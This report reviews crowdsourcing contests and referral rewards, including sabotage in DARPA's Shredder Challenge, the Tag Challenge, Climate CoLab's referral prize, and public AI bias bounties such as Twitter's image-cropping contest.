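Manuel Cebrian, a member of the MIT balloon team, entered with a group from the University of California San Diego. The group started two weeks late and put the shreds on a shared virtual table that anyone could use through a website. Volunteers moved the pieces directly and discussed them in an online chat. Software grouped similar pieces, such as blank ones or those with coffee stains.

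If the team won, volunteers would get $1 for each correct match between two pieces. Their recruiters would get 50 cents, the recruiters' recruiters 25 cents, and so on. Each match would cost less than $2 in total, so the prize could cover at least 25,000 matches. Federal News Network reported that the team recruited 3,500 people in a week, although the website's log contains moves by only 2,106.

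The crowd solved the first three puzzles in four days, which put the team in second place. The second puzzle took three times as many joins and person-hours as the first. But about six times as many people worked on it, so the crowd solved both in about 12 hours.

Most volunteers contributed little. In each puzzle, at most 10 per cent of users made half of the progress. The third puzzle had about twice as many users as the second, but the number who made a correct join was no higher. Referral rewards may therefore be most useful here for finding a few very good people. The team also had to keep recruiting, because about three-quarters of users typically didn't return for the next puzzle.

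The crowd quickly corrected honest mistakes. On the third puzzle, when somebody broke a correct join, the crowd restored it within two minutes 79 per cent of the time and within an hour 94 per cent.

### How two people undid the work of hundreds

The sabotage began about two days into the fourth puzzle, on the night after DARPA updated its public leader board to show the team's progress. The attacker first scattered pieces that the crowd had put together. When volunteers started repairing the damage, he piled pieces on top of one another instead, so the volunteers had to unstack them before matching them again.

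Nicolas Stefanovitch, a data scientist, Cebrian and others later used the website's log of moves to reconstruct the attacks. The table compares the first attack with the work it destroyed, and a later, smaller attack with the crowd's repair.

| | People | Moves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the fourth puzzle before the first attack | 342 | 39,299 | 38 hours |
| Destroying that progress | 1 | 416 | 55 minutes |
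| The smaller attack | 1 | 190 | 133 seconds |
| Repairing the smaller attack | 16 | 628 | 199 seconds |

The first attacker needed about 1 per cent of the moves and 2.4 per cent of the time that the crowd had used. He made a move about every eight seconds, which isn't especially fast, and 18 volunteers made 473 moves during the attack.

The smaller attack broke 88 correct joins, and volunteers restored 86 of them in just over three minutes. The repair took about 14 minutes of their combined time, while the attack took just over two minutes of the attacker's. Stefanovitch could measure the repair only for this attack, because the team hadn't noticed it and the crowd dealt with it alone. After two larger attacks, the team took the website offline for 8 to 12 hours and restored an earlier version of the board. During a 54-minute pause in the largest attack, volunteers tried to repair the damage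 and failed.

The team could restore the board from a backup, but the crowd's enthusiasm didn't return. Almost all the earlier users came back at least once, but no new ones joined. The crowd took about ten times as long as before to recover from setbacks. In the remaining two weeks it completed only about a tenth of the fourth puzzle, and the team finished sixth.

Stefanovitch and Cebrian conclude that the attacks did most of their harm by driving people away. But the team's own defences may have contributed to the harm. According to Harris, the team limited users to one move every 30 seconds, stopped them from stacking pieces and required registration. The time limit would have slowed the most productive volunteers, and registration could have put off newcomers. Comparing the crowd before and after the attacks cannot separate these effects from discouragement caused by the attacks.

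Just two people, using eight user names, seem to have carried out all the known attacks. Harris tracked down one of them, a programmer he calls Adam, who had entered the contest with a friend and reached the top 50. Adam told Harris that he had found nothing in the rules against infiltrating a rival's crowd. His most effective tool was a feature the San Diego team had added to help volunteers, which let them select many pieces at once. With it he could pick up a large part of the puzzle and drop it in a single pile.

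When the team banned Adam's accounts, he opened new ones. When it blocked his internet address, he used a neighbour's wifi and a service that disguised his location. In an anonymous e-mail to the team, he also claimed to have recruited an army of helpers on the message board 4chan. The log shows a rush of new users around that time, but very little damage from them. Stefanovitch suspects that any such helpers soon got bored because they had nothing to gain.

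Honest volunteers were hard to tell apart from saboteurs because they also moved pieces rapidly when repairing damage. Stefanovitch turned the log into an animation to find the attacks, then linked accounts that had used the same internet address. This took him about six months.

### When attacking a rival pays

The attacks led Cebrian to ask whether sabotage was a freak event or something organisers should expect. *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2014), which he co-wrote, models two teams competing for one prize. Each team first decides whether to work privately or to crowdsource. Crowdsourcing is more productive, by an amount nobody knows in advance, but exposes a team to attack. The teams then see each other's progress and decide whether to attack. An attack costs the attacker a fixed share of the prize and sets the victim back by a fixed amount.

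Suppose both teams crowdsource for a prize of $10,000, an attack costs $2,000, and the leader is only slightly ahead. The trailing team would overtake the leader if it alone attacked, but the leader would still win if both teams attacked. The table shows the leader's profit first and the trailing team's second.

| | Trailing team attacks | Trailing team doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader attacks** | $8,000, −$2,000 | $8,000, $0 |
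| **Leader doesn't** | $0, $8,000 | $10,000, $0 |

If the leader doesn't attack, the trailing team should. But if the trailing team attacks, the leader should too. The trailing team would then do better to save its $2,000, and the leader would no longer need to attack. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium each team chooses at random, with odds that leave the other team indifferent between its options.

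The leader always gets $8,000 by attacking, and holding back is also worth $8,000 on average if the trailing team attacks 20 per cent of the time. The trailing team always gets nothing by holding back, and attacking is also worth nothing on average if the leader attacks 80 per cent of the time. In general, if an attack costs a share q of the prize, the trailing team attacks with probability q and the leader with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of attacks is always one.

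The trailing team wins only if it attacks and the leader doesn't, which has probability q², or 4 per cent in the example. If the cost of an attack rises to $6,000, the trailing team attacks 60 per cent of the time and wins 36 per cent of the time, and the teams waste an average of $6,000 on attacks instead of $2,000. The paper's main result is that making attacks more expensive doesn't make them rarer. It discourages the leader from attacking, which makes an attack by the trailing team more likely to succeed.

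This result doesn't always hold if attacks can fail. An attack that works only 40 per cent of the time is worth at most $4,000, so if it costs more than that, neither team attacks. Cebrian told Harris that he couldn't think of any technical or financial way to stop sabotage, but in this version of his own model, teams don't launch attacks that are both unreliable and expensive.

Limiting the damage is a safer defence. In the model, a private team's productivity is 0, and a crowdsourcing team's is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If an attack reduces productivity by d, the chance that two crowdsourcing teams are close enough in productivity for an attack to matter is 1 − (1 − d)². The chance is 36 per cent if d is 0.2 and 96 per cent if d is 0.8.

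The damage also affects whether teams crowdsource. Against a private rival, a team that also works privately wins half the time, while one that crowdsources wins with probability 1 − d, so it should crowdsource only if d is below one half. When d is below one half, Naroditskiy and colleagues find that both teams crowdsource, however little an attack costs. If d is 0.8, two crowdsourcing teams have reason to keep crowdsourcing only if an attack costs at least 94 per cent of the prize.

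Adam doesn't fit this model, in which teams attack only to win the prize. His team was too far behind to win by wrecking San Diego's board, and he told Harris that he hadn't expected to win and had acted out of mischief. In his e-mail, he had also complained that crowdsourcing was "basically cheating" in what should have been a test of software. Making attacks harder might deter somebody who attacks for fun, although Adam got around the first few obstacles.

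The model also has only two teams, which meet once. Naroditskiy and colleagues suggest that teams might behave better if they expected to meet again, and call for experiments to test their results. *Rating Protocol Design for Extortion and Cooperation in the Crowdsourcing Contest Dilemma* (2017) adds a rating system to a similar game to discourage attacks.

### Five people in five cities

On 31 March 2012, the Tag Challenge asked teams to find and photograph five volunteers playing "suspects" in Washington, New York, London, Stockholm and Bratislava. At 8 am local time in each city, the organisers published a photograph of the suspect, who then followed a planned route for 12 hours. The New York suspect started at Columbia University, had breakfast nearby and took the subway to the World Trade Center site. Each suspect wore a T-shirt with the contest's logo and a secret code, which had to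 be legible in the team's photograph. The US State Department funded the contest, and the prize was $5,000.

Cebrian was also on the winning team, CrowdScanner. Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues (2013), in *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization*, describe its rewards:

- $500 for a photograph of a suspect that the organisers accepted
- $100 for the person who had recruited the photographer
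- $1 for each of the first 2,000 recruits, paid to whoever had recruited them

For five suspects, this adds up to exactly $5,000. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*, call the scheme recursive, but it paid only one step up the chain. Unlike the MIT rule, it also paid for recruits who found nothing. This gave people a reason to recruit even if they doubted their friends would see a suspect, but also rewarded them for signing up invented friends.

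CrowdScanner found the suspects in Bratislava, Washington and New York, the last of them less than an hour before the deadline. No other team found more than one. None of CrowdScanner's organisers was in a target city. Some worked only an hour from London, but the team never found the suspect there.

The rewards may not have contributed much to this result. The team received only one photograph from each of the three cities, and at least two of the finders were already interested in crowdsourcing. One was a computer science graduate, and the other was David Alan Grier, president of the IEEE Computer Society, who made a podcast on the subject. Most visitors to the team's website came from a post on Slashdot, a technology news site, and from comments the team had left in online forums, while the team's Facebook page had fewer than 50 "likes".

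Rahwan and colleagues argue that credibility was more important. Somebody with a photograph had to have heard of the team, trust it to pay and expect it to win. A rival, TeamRave, offered finders $1,000 for each photograph, twice what CrowdScanner offered, but nothing for recruiting. TeamRave did worse but was also much less well known, so the contest cannot show which reward was better.

Other teams tried to gain credibility dishonestly or to damage CrowdScanner's. One, Tag Team, posted tweets attacking CrowdScanner's competence. Its Twitter following rose overnight from 37 to more than 12,000, presumably because it bought fake followers. Another rival ran an account with almost the same name as the organisers' and copied their tweets. CrowdScanner suspected that this impostor was trying to intercept photographs. That could have done more harm than a false report, because a genuine photograph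 was valuable to any team that got it.

Somebody also uploaded four files to CrowdScanner within three minutes, each supposedly showing a different suspect. All four were copies of the same computer program, which may have been an attempt to infect the team's systems. The team could inspect every submission by hand and contact the people who sent the genuine photographs, but only because it received so few.

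### Aiming messages at the right city

Recruiters in the Tag Challenge, unlike those in the balloon hunt, knew which five cities to search and could contact people who lived there. To see whether they did, Rutherford and colleagues examined 1,263 tweets about the contest, leaving out those sent by the teams.

As the contest approached, the share of tweets that mentioned a particular user rose to about 70 per cent. About 65 per cent of the users mentioned were in a target city. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 46 per cent, which the researchers treat as the share of messages that reached a target city.

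London and New York get a lot of messages anyway, so Rutherford and colleagues needed an estimate of how many would have arrived without any deliberate aim. They simulated a message that passes between 280 large metropolitan areas, using the number of flights between two places as a stand-in for how much people there communicate. At each step, one of two things happens:

1. With probability g, the sender aims the message. It goes to whichever connected city is closest to a target city, or to a target city itself if there is a connection.
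2. Otherwise, the message has a 39 per cent chance of staying where it is. If it moves, it is more likely to go to a city with many flights from the current one.

After a million steps, the researchers calculated how often the message had been in a target city. With no aiming, it was there 5 per cent of the time. Getting close to 46 per cent required a g of about 30 per cent, so they estimate that about one in three recruiting messages was aimed at a target city. They consider this a minimum, because simulated senders can use any connection to a target city, however weak, whereas a real person may know nobody there.

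But the estimate could also be too high. Where a real tweet starts matters a great deal, but the simulation runs for a million steps, which erases the effect of the starting point. Many of the people tweeting about the contest may already have lived in the target cities. Under the model's assumption, at least 39 per cent of their messages would stay in the same city without deliberate targeting, which is not far below 46 per cent. A better test would be how often people outside the five cities contacted people inside them.

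Mentioning somebody in a tweet isn't always an attempt to recruit them, either. But visitors to the contest's website also tended to come from closer to the target cities as the day approached, although local news coverage could also have caused this. Neither result shows whether rewards made people aim their messages, because the data cover supporters of every team and people who supported none.

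### Contests that needed the press

In a 2020 review of ten contests, Rutherford and colleagues list an unexpected lesson from each. The table summarises these lessons. It dates Langley Castle and MyHeartMap by when they took place, whereas the review gives 2014 and 2011.

| Contest | Year | Task | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA Network Challenge | 2009 | Finding balloons | False information is inevitable |
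| Shredder Challenge | 2011 | Reassembling documents | Saboteurs have disproportionate power |
| Nexus 7 (More Eyes) | 2011 | Gathering intelligence | Privacy concerns limit participation |
| Langley Castle | 2011 | Finding "knights" | Similar friends recruit one another faster |
| MyHeartMap | 2012 | Mapping defibrillators | Social media needs mass media |
| Tag Challenge | 2012 | Finding people | False information and sabotage are inevitable |
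| CLIQR Quest | 2012 | Search through social networks | Social media needs mass media; false information and sabotage are inevitable |
| WeHealth | 2015 | Health | Privacy concerns limit participation |
| FiftyNifty | 2017 | Contacting representatives | Polarisation hampers recruitment across party lines |
| Black Rock Atlas | 2018 | Finding people at Burning Man | Social media needs mass media |

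"Inevitable" is a strong word for something seen in a handful of contests, most of which ran only once. But three of the ten needed help from the press, so even with referral rewards, an organiser may need a newspaper story to reach the first few thousand people. CLIQR Quest, another DARPA contest, ended without a winner. In MyHeartMap, about 300 teams and individuals reported more than 1,500 defibrillators. Its organisers, at the University of Pennsylvania, offered $10,000 to whoever located the most in Philadelphia, as long as entrants found at least 750 in total or one team found 500. They also paid $50 for photographs of certain defibrillators chosen in advance.

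### What made a crowd vulnerable

The San Diego crowd was vulnerable mainly because everyone worked on the same board. In the balloon hunt and the Tag Challenge, each report was separate, so a false one wasted some of the team's time but didn't affect the others. On the shared board, a single move could break joins that other people had made, and breaking them was much easier than finding them. Adding volunteers offered little protection, since they produced more work that an attacker could destroy.

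The board was also open to rivals, who could copy the crowd's work as well as wreck it. The other teams avoided both risks by working privately, but they had to do without thousands of volunteers. As a compromise, the team could have let newcomers suggest matches and changed the board only when several other people agreed. It did plan an invitation-only board for its best performers. Since a tenth of the users made half the progress, such a board might have kept much of the crowd's output, though talented newcomers would have had to prove themselves first.

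In the Tag Challenge, the team was most vulnerable when a finder chose where to send a photograph. Because only one photograph came from each city, an impostor who fooled a single finder could have made the team miss a suspect.

Short deadlines made sabotage more effective in both contests. The San Diego team had backups and could undo the damage to its board, but it couldn't recover the lost days, and the winners finished a week after Adam sent his e-mail.

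## The Climate CoLab referral prize: recruiting people with ideas

MIT set up a website called Climate CoLab to collect the public's plans for cutting carbon emissions. From 2014 to 2016 it also offered money to whoever recruited the author of the best plan. The organisers of the balloon, shredder and Tag contests could check entries quickly because they knew the right answers in advance. A plan for cutting emissions has no right answer, so somebody has to judge it against other plans.

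Anyone could register and submit a proposal, alone or in a team. CoLab typically held more than a dozen contests a year, on topics such as transport and public attitudes to climate change. Expert judges chose semi-finalists, advised them on improving their proposals, and later picked finalists and winners. Members voted for a separate set of winners. One proposal usually received a grand prize of $10,000. Climate CoLab's *Contest Winners & Awardees* lists 18 contests, 582 submissions and 34 winners for the 2014 round.

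### How the prize worked

Duhaime and colleagues ran the referral contest, the Social Network Prize, and modelled it on the balloon team's rule. The grand-prize winner's recruiter would get $1,000, and the people further up the chain would get $500, $250 and so on. The winner would get the full $10,000 with or without a recruiter. The referral rewards were additional and always totalled less than $2,000.

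This made fake identities less profitable than in the balloon hunt, where they could nearly double a finder's payment. A CoLab winner who posed as their own recruiter would have gained 10 per cent, and one who invented any number of recruiters would have gained less than 20 per cent.

People who opened a referral link saw a page about the prize. They could enter an e-mail address to get their own link without joining CoLab, so someone who had no ideas about climate change could still earn money by referring a friend who did. The page stored a cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a browser. If someone later joined CoLab using the same browser, the researchers could connect them to a chain of links, but they missed people who came back on a different browser.

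Staff posted the first links on the CoLab website, on social media and in messages to members. Other links went to specialists. *MIT's Climate CoLab is Crowdsourcing Solutions to Climate Change* (AJ, 2014), a message to a mailing list on building simulation, included a link and an invitation to enter the contest on energy-efficient buildings.

### From 36,000 clicks to nine winners

More than 36,000 people in over 100 countries opened a link. Over 1,000 of them made their own link, and 351 people joined CoLab. The table compares these 351 with everyone else who had joined by July 2017.

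| | Joined through the prize | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 351 | 78,039 |
| Proposal authors | 57 (16.2%) | 1,227 (1.6%) |
| Finalists | 16 (4.6%) | 228 (0.3%) |
| Winners | 9 (2.6%) | 120 (0.2%) |

The recruits were about ten times as likely as other members to write a proposal, and about sixteen times as likely to become finalists.

Duhaime and colleagues made two mistakes in reporting this comparison. They give the share of finalists among other members as 0.003 per cent, which would be about two people, but there were 228, or 0.3 per cent. They also report chi-square statistics of 137,353 for authors and 130,757 for finalists. Chi-square measures how far a set of counts departs from what chance would produce, and in a two-by-two comparison it cannot exceed the number of people, which was 78,390. The published counts give about 467 and 205, which are still far too large to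 be due to chance, so the conclusion that the groups differed holds.

### Why the recruits entered more often

Nobody assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups could have differed for reasons unrelated to the referral reward. The recruits registered after following a link about a prize for the best proposal, while other people registered for other purposes. Climate CoLab's *Contest Rules* tell parents of under-18s to register to submit a child's proposal or vote, so many of the 78,039 may have joined only to vote for a friend. If one in ten of them joined intending to enter, and 16 per cent of those people did, that would produce the 1.6 per cent in the table without any difference between those intending to enter and the recruits.

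The groups also joined at different times. Most of the referral data come from 2014, when the staff promoted the prize hardest and entries were due by 20 July. According to MIT News' *Confronting climate change from the bottom up*, CoLab had just over 10,500 members in late 2013, so more than 85 per cent of the other members joined after then. Some must have arrived between contests, or too late to enter one before the data end. It would be fairer to compare the referred members with people who joined in the same weeks through an ordinary link to the same contests.

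It isn't clear how many of the 351 came because of the reward. Staff members couldn't win the referral prize, so they had no financial reason to share their links. Duhaime and colleagues count 309 recruits who came through a staff link or an existing member, but don't separate the two. Someone already reading the CoLab website who clicked on the notice about the referral prize and then registered would also count as a recruit.

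Comparing only people who wrote proposals avoids some of these problems. Of the 57 recruited authors, 16 (28 per cent) became finalists, compared with 19 per cent of other authors. At the lower rate, about 11 recruited authors would have become finalists. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The comparison also doesn't account for the number of rivals in each contest, and recruits may have faced fewer.

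These figures count people, not proposals. Climate CoLab's *2014 Contest Rules* required every co-author to register, so a successful team of four could add four finalists. If some of the 16 worked together, the test overstates the evidence. Recruits who reached the final won about as often as other finalists (56 per cent compared with 53 per cent).

### The 42 people further down the chain

Only 42 of the 351 joined through someone who had also come through the prize and wasn't yet a member. These are the people a recursive reward is supposed to reach. Five of them wrote proposals, three became finalists and two won their contests. The 2014 grand prize went to one of the two winning proposals, Danielle Dahan's plan for a course teaching building technicians to maintain energy-efficient buildings, so the organisers owed referral rewards that year.

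Three of the five indirectly recruited authors became finalists (60 per cent), compared with 13 of the 52 who came directly from a member or a staff link (25 per cent). Duhaime and colleagues call this modest evidence that indirect recruits write better proposals, but the p-value is 0.129. If the 16 finalists had been chosen at random from the 57 authors, at least three of these five would have been finalists about 13 per cent of the time. If the judges had turned down one of the three, the rate for indirect recruits would have been 40 per cent.

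The indirect recruits were also slightly less likely to write a proposal, although that difference could easily be chance. Of all the recruits who joined, 7 per cent of the indirect ones and 4 per cent of the direct ones became finalists. This apparent advantage amounts to one person, since the 42 indirect recruits would have produced about two finalists at the direct recruits' rate.

Duhaime and colleagues suggest that existing members had already told their best-informed friends about CoLab, and that the prize reached more distant people with new ideas. This would fit the InnoCentive evidence on solvers from other fields. In CoLab's member survey, 80 per cent of the 55 recruits who answered lived outside the United States, compared with 54 per cent of all respondents. But the recruits were similar to other members in education and age, so they lived farther away but weren't clearly different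 in other ways. The researchers also note that all eight finalists among those recruits lived abroad. Even if finalists were no more likely than other recruits to live abroad, there would be about a one in six chance that all eight did.

Even a clear advantage for the 42 would not show that the recursive part of the reward caused it. A one-step reward would also have paid $1,000 to whoever recruited the grand-prize winner. The recursive part gave someone a reason to tell that recruiter about the contest, but nobody knows whether it made a difference.

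### Whether to tell a rival

People who might win a contest have a reason not to invite talented friends. *Social Sourcing* (2021) presents a model in which the most capable entrants may prefer to invite nobody, which could limit the quality of the best entry.

The CoLab referral rewards were large enough to make recruiting a rival worthwhile for most people. Suppose Ann has a chance p of winning the $10,000 prize, and a friend who entered would have a chance q, reducing every other entrant's chance by the same proportion. If Ann tells the friend, she loses p × q × $10,000 on average and gains q × $1,000. She comes out ahead whenever p is below 10 per cent, however good the friend is. With 582 submissions in 2014, few people can have had a chance that high. But a favourite with a 20 per cent chance would lose $200 on average by telling a friend with a 10 per cent chance, and gain only $100.

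*Social Sourcing* proposes paying a full prize to every entrant who beats everybody except their own recruits. If Ann recruits Ben, and he comes first and she comes second, both get the prize. Ann no longer loses anything by recruiting someone better than herself, but the organiser may have to pay several full prizes. Unless the organiser checks identities, Ann could also collect two prizes by submitting a second strong entry under an invented recruit's name.

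### A randomised test with charity points

Naroditskiy, Stein and colleagues (2014), in *Referral Incentives in Crowdfunding*, did compare recursive and one-step rewards at random, though in a charity campaign. They built a website to support a Cancer Research UK appeal. Each person who signed up added one point to a public total, and the appeal would receive £500 when the total reached certain thresholds. The website then asked people to invite their friends and assigned each person at random to one of four offers:

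- no extra points for a referral
- one extra point for each friend who signed up
- three extra points for each friend who signed up
- one extra point for each friend, half a point for each friend's friend, a quarter for the next step, and so on

The results cover 412 people, mostly students at the University of Southampton.

| | No extra points | One point | Three points | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
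| People | 102 | 104 | 103 | 103 |
| Used a sharing link or button | 10% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| Brought at least one visitor | 6% | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| Brought at least one sign-up | 2% | 5% | 11% | 1% |
| Total sign-ups | 5 | 6 | 24 | 2 |

The three-point offer did best on every measure, and its lead over the recursive offer in sign-ups was statistically significant. But it also awarded three times as much for a direct referral. The one-point offer is a better comparison because it awarded the same amount for a direct referral as the recursive offer. One person brought in a sign-up under the recursive offer and five did under the one-point offer, a difference that could well be chance. The experiment provides no evidence that the recursive part helped, and it was too small to show that it did harm.

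The recursive part also had little chance to work, because nobody who signed up through a referral went on to recruit anyone else. By contrast, Gershon and Jiang (2024) found in *Referral Contagion* that referred customers made more successful referrals than other customers did, even after allowing for how much each customer bought.

The points were also a weak incentive. People who made referrals received nothing for them personally, and the next donation required 10,000 points, but the total never got much above 2,000. Naroditskiy and colleagues had already redesigned the website after users complained that the points were hard to understand, and they excluded everyone who had signed up before the change. One person brought in eight of the 24 sign-ups under the three-point offer, so the totals depend heavily on a few people. The researchers counted shares, visits and sign-ups, but gave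 the people who signed up no problem to solve, so the study could not test whether a recursive reward finds better solvers.

No one appears to have published a later randomised comparison of recursive and one-step referral rewards. Researchers have since run much larger referral experiments, but on other questions. In *Symbolic Incentives and the Recruitment of Volunteers for Citizen Science Projects*, Cicognani, Stein and colleagues studied e-mails to 384,168 people who lent their computers' spare capacity to science. Offering badges for direct referrals more than doubled the number of recruits, but the whole campaign brought in only 157 people.

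### Small, certain payments

The CoLab referral reward was large for the few people who might receive it but tiny on average. Even if a recruit had won the grand prize in all three years, the rewards would have averaged less than $6 per person who made a referral link. About 97 per cent of those who opened a link didn't make one of their own.

A guaranteed payment may recruit more people than a lottery. Vashistha, Cutrell and Thies (2015), in *Increasing the Reach of Snowball Sampling*, telephoned small groups of drivers in India with a one-question survey and asked them to tell their friends. In one group, everyone who answered got 10 rupees of phone credit, about 17 US cents. In three others, each person had a one in 100 chance of 1,000 rupees. The survey with the guaranteed payment reached about 800 people in a day, while those with lotteries spread to six, six and one. Yet when the researchers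 let 40 other drivers choose their payment, 26 preferred the lottery.

The researchers also ran a version in which the first five people all won, but it spread to only six more. Winners said that friends suspected a scam, and one stopped telling people after three friends had entered and lost. The researchers tried the guaranteed payment only once, so its success may have depended on a few unusually active people. That payment was also for answering, not for recruiting. People who send invitations may not need the same certainty. *Can Reward Uncertainty Encourage Social Referrals?*, an experiment with more than 160,000 customers of a Chinese telecommunications company, found that referrals worked best when senders' own rewards were uncertain.

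A contest for ideas could pay recruiters a fixed sum for each recruit who reaches the final. It can't pay everyone who answers, since most of the money would go to people with nothing to propose. At $100 each, rewards for CoLab's 16 recruited finalists would have cost $1,600, less than the limit on referral rewards for a single year.

CoLab could have compared that offer with the recursive one by showing each visitor to the prize page one of the two at random and counting the authors and finalists each offer brought in. But it would have needed far more visitors. Its 36,000 clicks would have yielded about 28 authors and eight finalists per offer, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

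## AI contests judged by people: bias bounties, DEF CON and the gpt-oss challenge

Climate CoLab's judges had to compare plans that nobody had tried. Judging reported flaws in an AI system is easier at first, because judges can often run the system again and see the flaw themselves. But they still have to decide how much harm the flaw could do and whether anyone already knew about it, and reasonable judges can disagree about both.

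### Twitter's image-cropping contest

In 2020 Twitter cropped picture previews around the point that a machine-learning model predicted people would look at first. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, describes how one user posted a picture of Barack Obama and a white politician, and the preview consistently left Obama out. Twitter's researchers then found that the model favoured women and lighter-skinned people. In May 2021 the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones.

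That summer Twitter invited the public to look for other harms. It gave entrants the model and the cropping code, which they could work on from 30 July to 6 August (Twitter, 2021). Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a website that runs security bounties, could enter. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), each entry needed a written account of the harm, the code and data to reproduce it, and the entrant's own estimate of its score. Four judges from AI and computer security graded the more than 30 entries.

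Twitter called this a "bias bounty", and later contests of the same kind have also used the name. In this report's terms, it was a prize contest with five fixed prizes. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) lists the amounts, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the findings.

| Prize | Amount | Finding |
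|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces |
| Second | $1,000 | In group photos it rarely picked out people with white hair |
| Third | $500 | In memes it favoured English over Arabic script |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | A simple change to an image could prevent cropping |

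Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Lausanne, won first prize. He built a tool that altered a face to make the model less likely to crop it out, then looked at what had changed. Comparing versions of the same face gives stronger evidence than comparing photographs of different people, which may also differ in lighting, background or pose.

Several entries reported similar harms, and the second-place entry confirmed the age bias that Kulynych had found. Under a bounty, the second report of that bias would have earned nothing. Twitter could pay both because its judges ranked whole entries. Paying for some repetition is reasonable when a finding is hard to check, because a second person who reaches the same result by another method has helped verify it.

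The contest was cheap for Twitter. Kendra Clarke, a member of its ethics team, said at the awards ceremony that the team would have needed a year to identify all these biases. Kayser-Bril notes that the $7,000 in prizes was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer. Winners got an average of $1,400 each, but the average across all entries was less than $240, and about 25 entrants got nothing. Kayser-Bril puts the average payment for a security flaw at over $10,000, although that figure also leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing.

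### Putting a number on harm

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team, told Tech Brew that the hardest part was writing the scoring rubric. It had to be concrete enough for judges to compare a finding about emojis with one about Arabic script, but broad enough to cover harms that nobody at Twitter had thought of. As Kucenko and colleagues describe it, the scoring worked like this:

1. The entrant classified the harm as unintentional, if it arose with ordinary pictures, or intentional, if somebody had to doctor a picture to cause it. Unintentional harms earned more points.
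2. Each type of harm had a base score. Stereotyping and under-representation, for example, were worth more than damage to someone's reputation or finances.
3. The judges adjusted the base score for the severity of the damage, the number of people affected, and how likely the harm was or how easily somebody could cause it. They also considered how well the entrant had justified and demonstrated the finding, and how creative it was.

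For an entry on social class, *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, the Cambridge computer scientist Verő used photographs of homes around the world, labelled by household income. For each of 31 subjects, such as floors or toothbrushes, Verő put a picture from the poorest quarter of homes beside one from the richest quarter and recorded which the model favoured. The model tended to favour poorer homes in pictures of rooms, perhaps because those rooms were more cluttered, and richer homes in pictures of small objects, because those objects were often shinier or had logos.

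Verő claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 20 for under-representation, 15 for erasure and 8 for damage to reputation, a base score of 63. The factors were 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for the number of people affected, 1.3 for likelihood, 1.0 for justification and 1.5 for clarity. Verő added them up and multiplied:

63 × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 63 × 6.3 = 396.9

Because the factors are added together, no single factor changes the total much. If the harm had affected fewer people and scored 1.0 instead of 1.3, the total would have fallen by 5 per cent, to 378. If Verő had left out stereotyping, the total would have fallen by 32 per cent, to 270.9. If the five factors had been multiplied instead, the same change in the number of people affected would have lowered the total by 23 per cent.

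Kucenko and colleagues report that the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies the harms of AI, objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. The group said this discourages entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. As Verő applied the rubric, the penalty for reporting harm to a small group was small. A bigger weakness was that an entrant could raise the score by naming more types of harm for the same result. Anyone with the data could repeat Verő's measurements, but whether a preview that centres on a cluttered room stereotypes poor people is a matter of opinion.

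The judges didn't have to accept entrants' own scores, but outsiders can't see how the judges handled those scores. Twitter never published the scores of the winning entries, which the League called a missed opportunity.

Kucenko and colleagues summarise a proposal by Globus-Harris and colleagues for scoring entries without relying on opinion. An entrant submits a group of people for whom a model performs badly and a replacement model that does better for that group. The organiser tests both models on data that entrants haven't seen. If the replacement does better, the organiser uses it for that group and pays the entrant according to the size of the group and of the improvement.

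Suppose a model has an error rate of 20 per cent, and an entrant finds a group, making up 5 per cent of the population, for which the rate is 30 per cent. If a replacement model cuts the group's rate to 20 per cent, the overall error rate falls by half a percentage point. An organiser who pays only for improvements of at least that size can accept at most 40 findings, because the error rate cannot fall below zero, and so knows the largest possible bill in advance.

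But small groups do much worse under this rule than under Twitter's. If a group makes up one in 200 people, even a replacement that removed every error for that group would lower the overall rate by only 0.15 points, too little to earn anything in this example. The method also needs data with known right answers, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans, and no such record exists for whether a picture is demeaning. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automatic searches did better than those who relied on algorithms alone, so people may still be useful for finding the groups even when a computer can score the results.

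### Bias bounties after Twitter

Twitter has not run another public bias bounty. Kucenko and colleagues searched for others in November 2024 and found four more organisers, all American. None was a company inviting the public to test its own product, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would do so in 2022.

In 2022, Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit founded by people who had run Twitter's contest, offered $16,000 in prizes for models that labelled computer-generated faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. The organisers scored the models on accuracy, differences in accuracy between groups, and speed, among other things. Kucenko and colleagues found no published results, and the organisation's website had disappeared.

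The US Defense Department's 2024 contest was closer to Twitter's. People in the United States questioned a chatbot and reported discriminatory answers relevant to the department's work. Keith Hoodlet, a security specialist, won first prize for showing, among other things, that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. The three main prizes totaled $16,000 of the $24,000 available. Entrants who passed a qualifying stage received $250 each, so the remaining $8,000 could pay 32 of them.

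The security company Bugcrowd sells a private service that pays testers more for finding more severe biases. This is a bounty in the strict sense, but only testers the company trusts can take part.

Chowdhury went on to lead Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that ran four sets of challenges between May 2024 and November 2025. The first three each offered about $10,000. In the first, beginners looked for gaps in a data set and wrote prompts that produced harmful answers, while advanced entrants built a model to predict which prompts would do so. The second set was about detecting disguised extremist images, the third about recommending sites for planting trees, and the fourth about making video calls work better for neurodivergent people.

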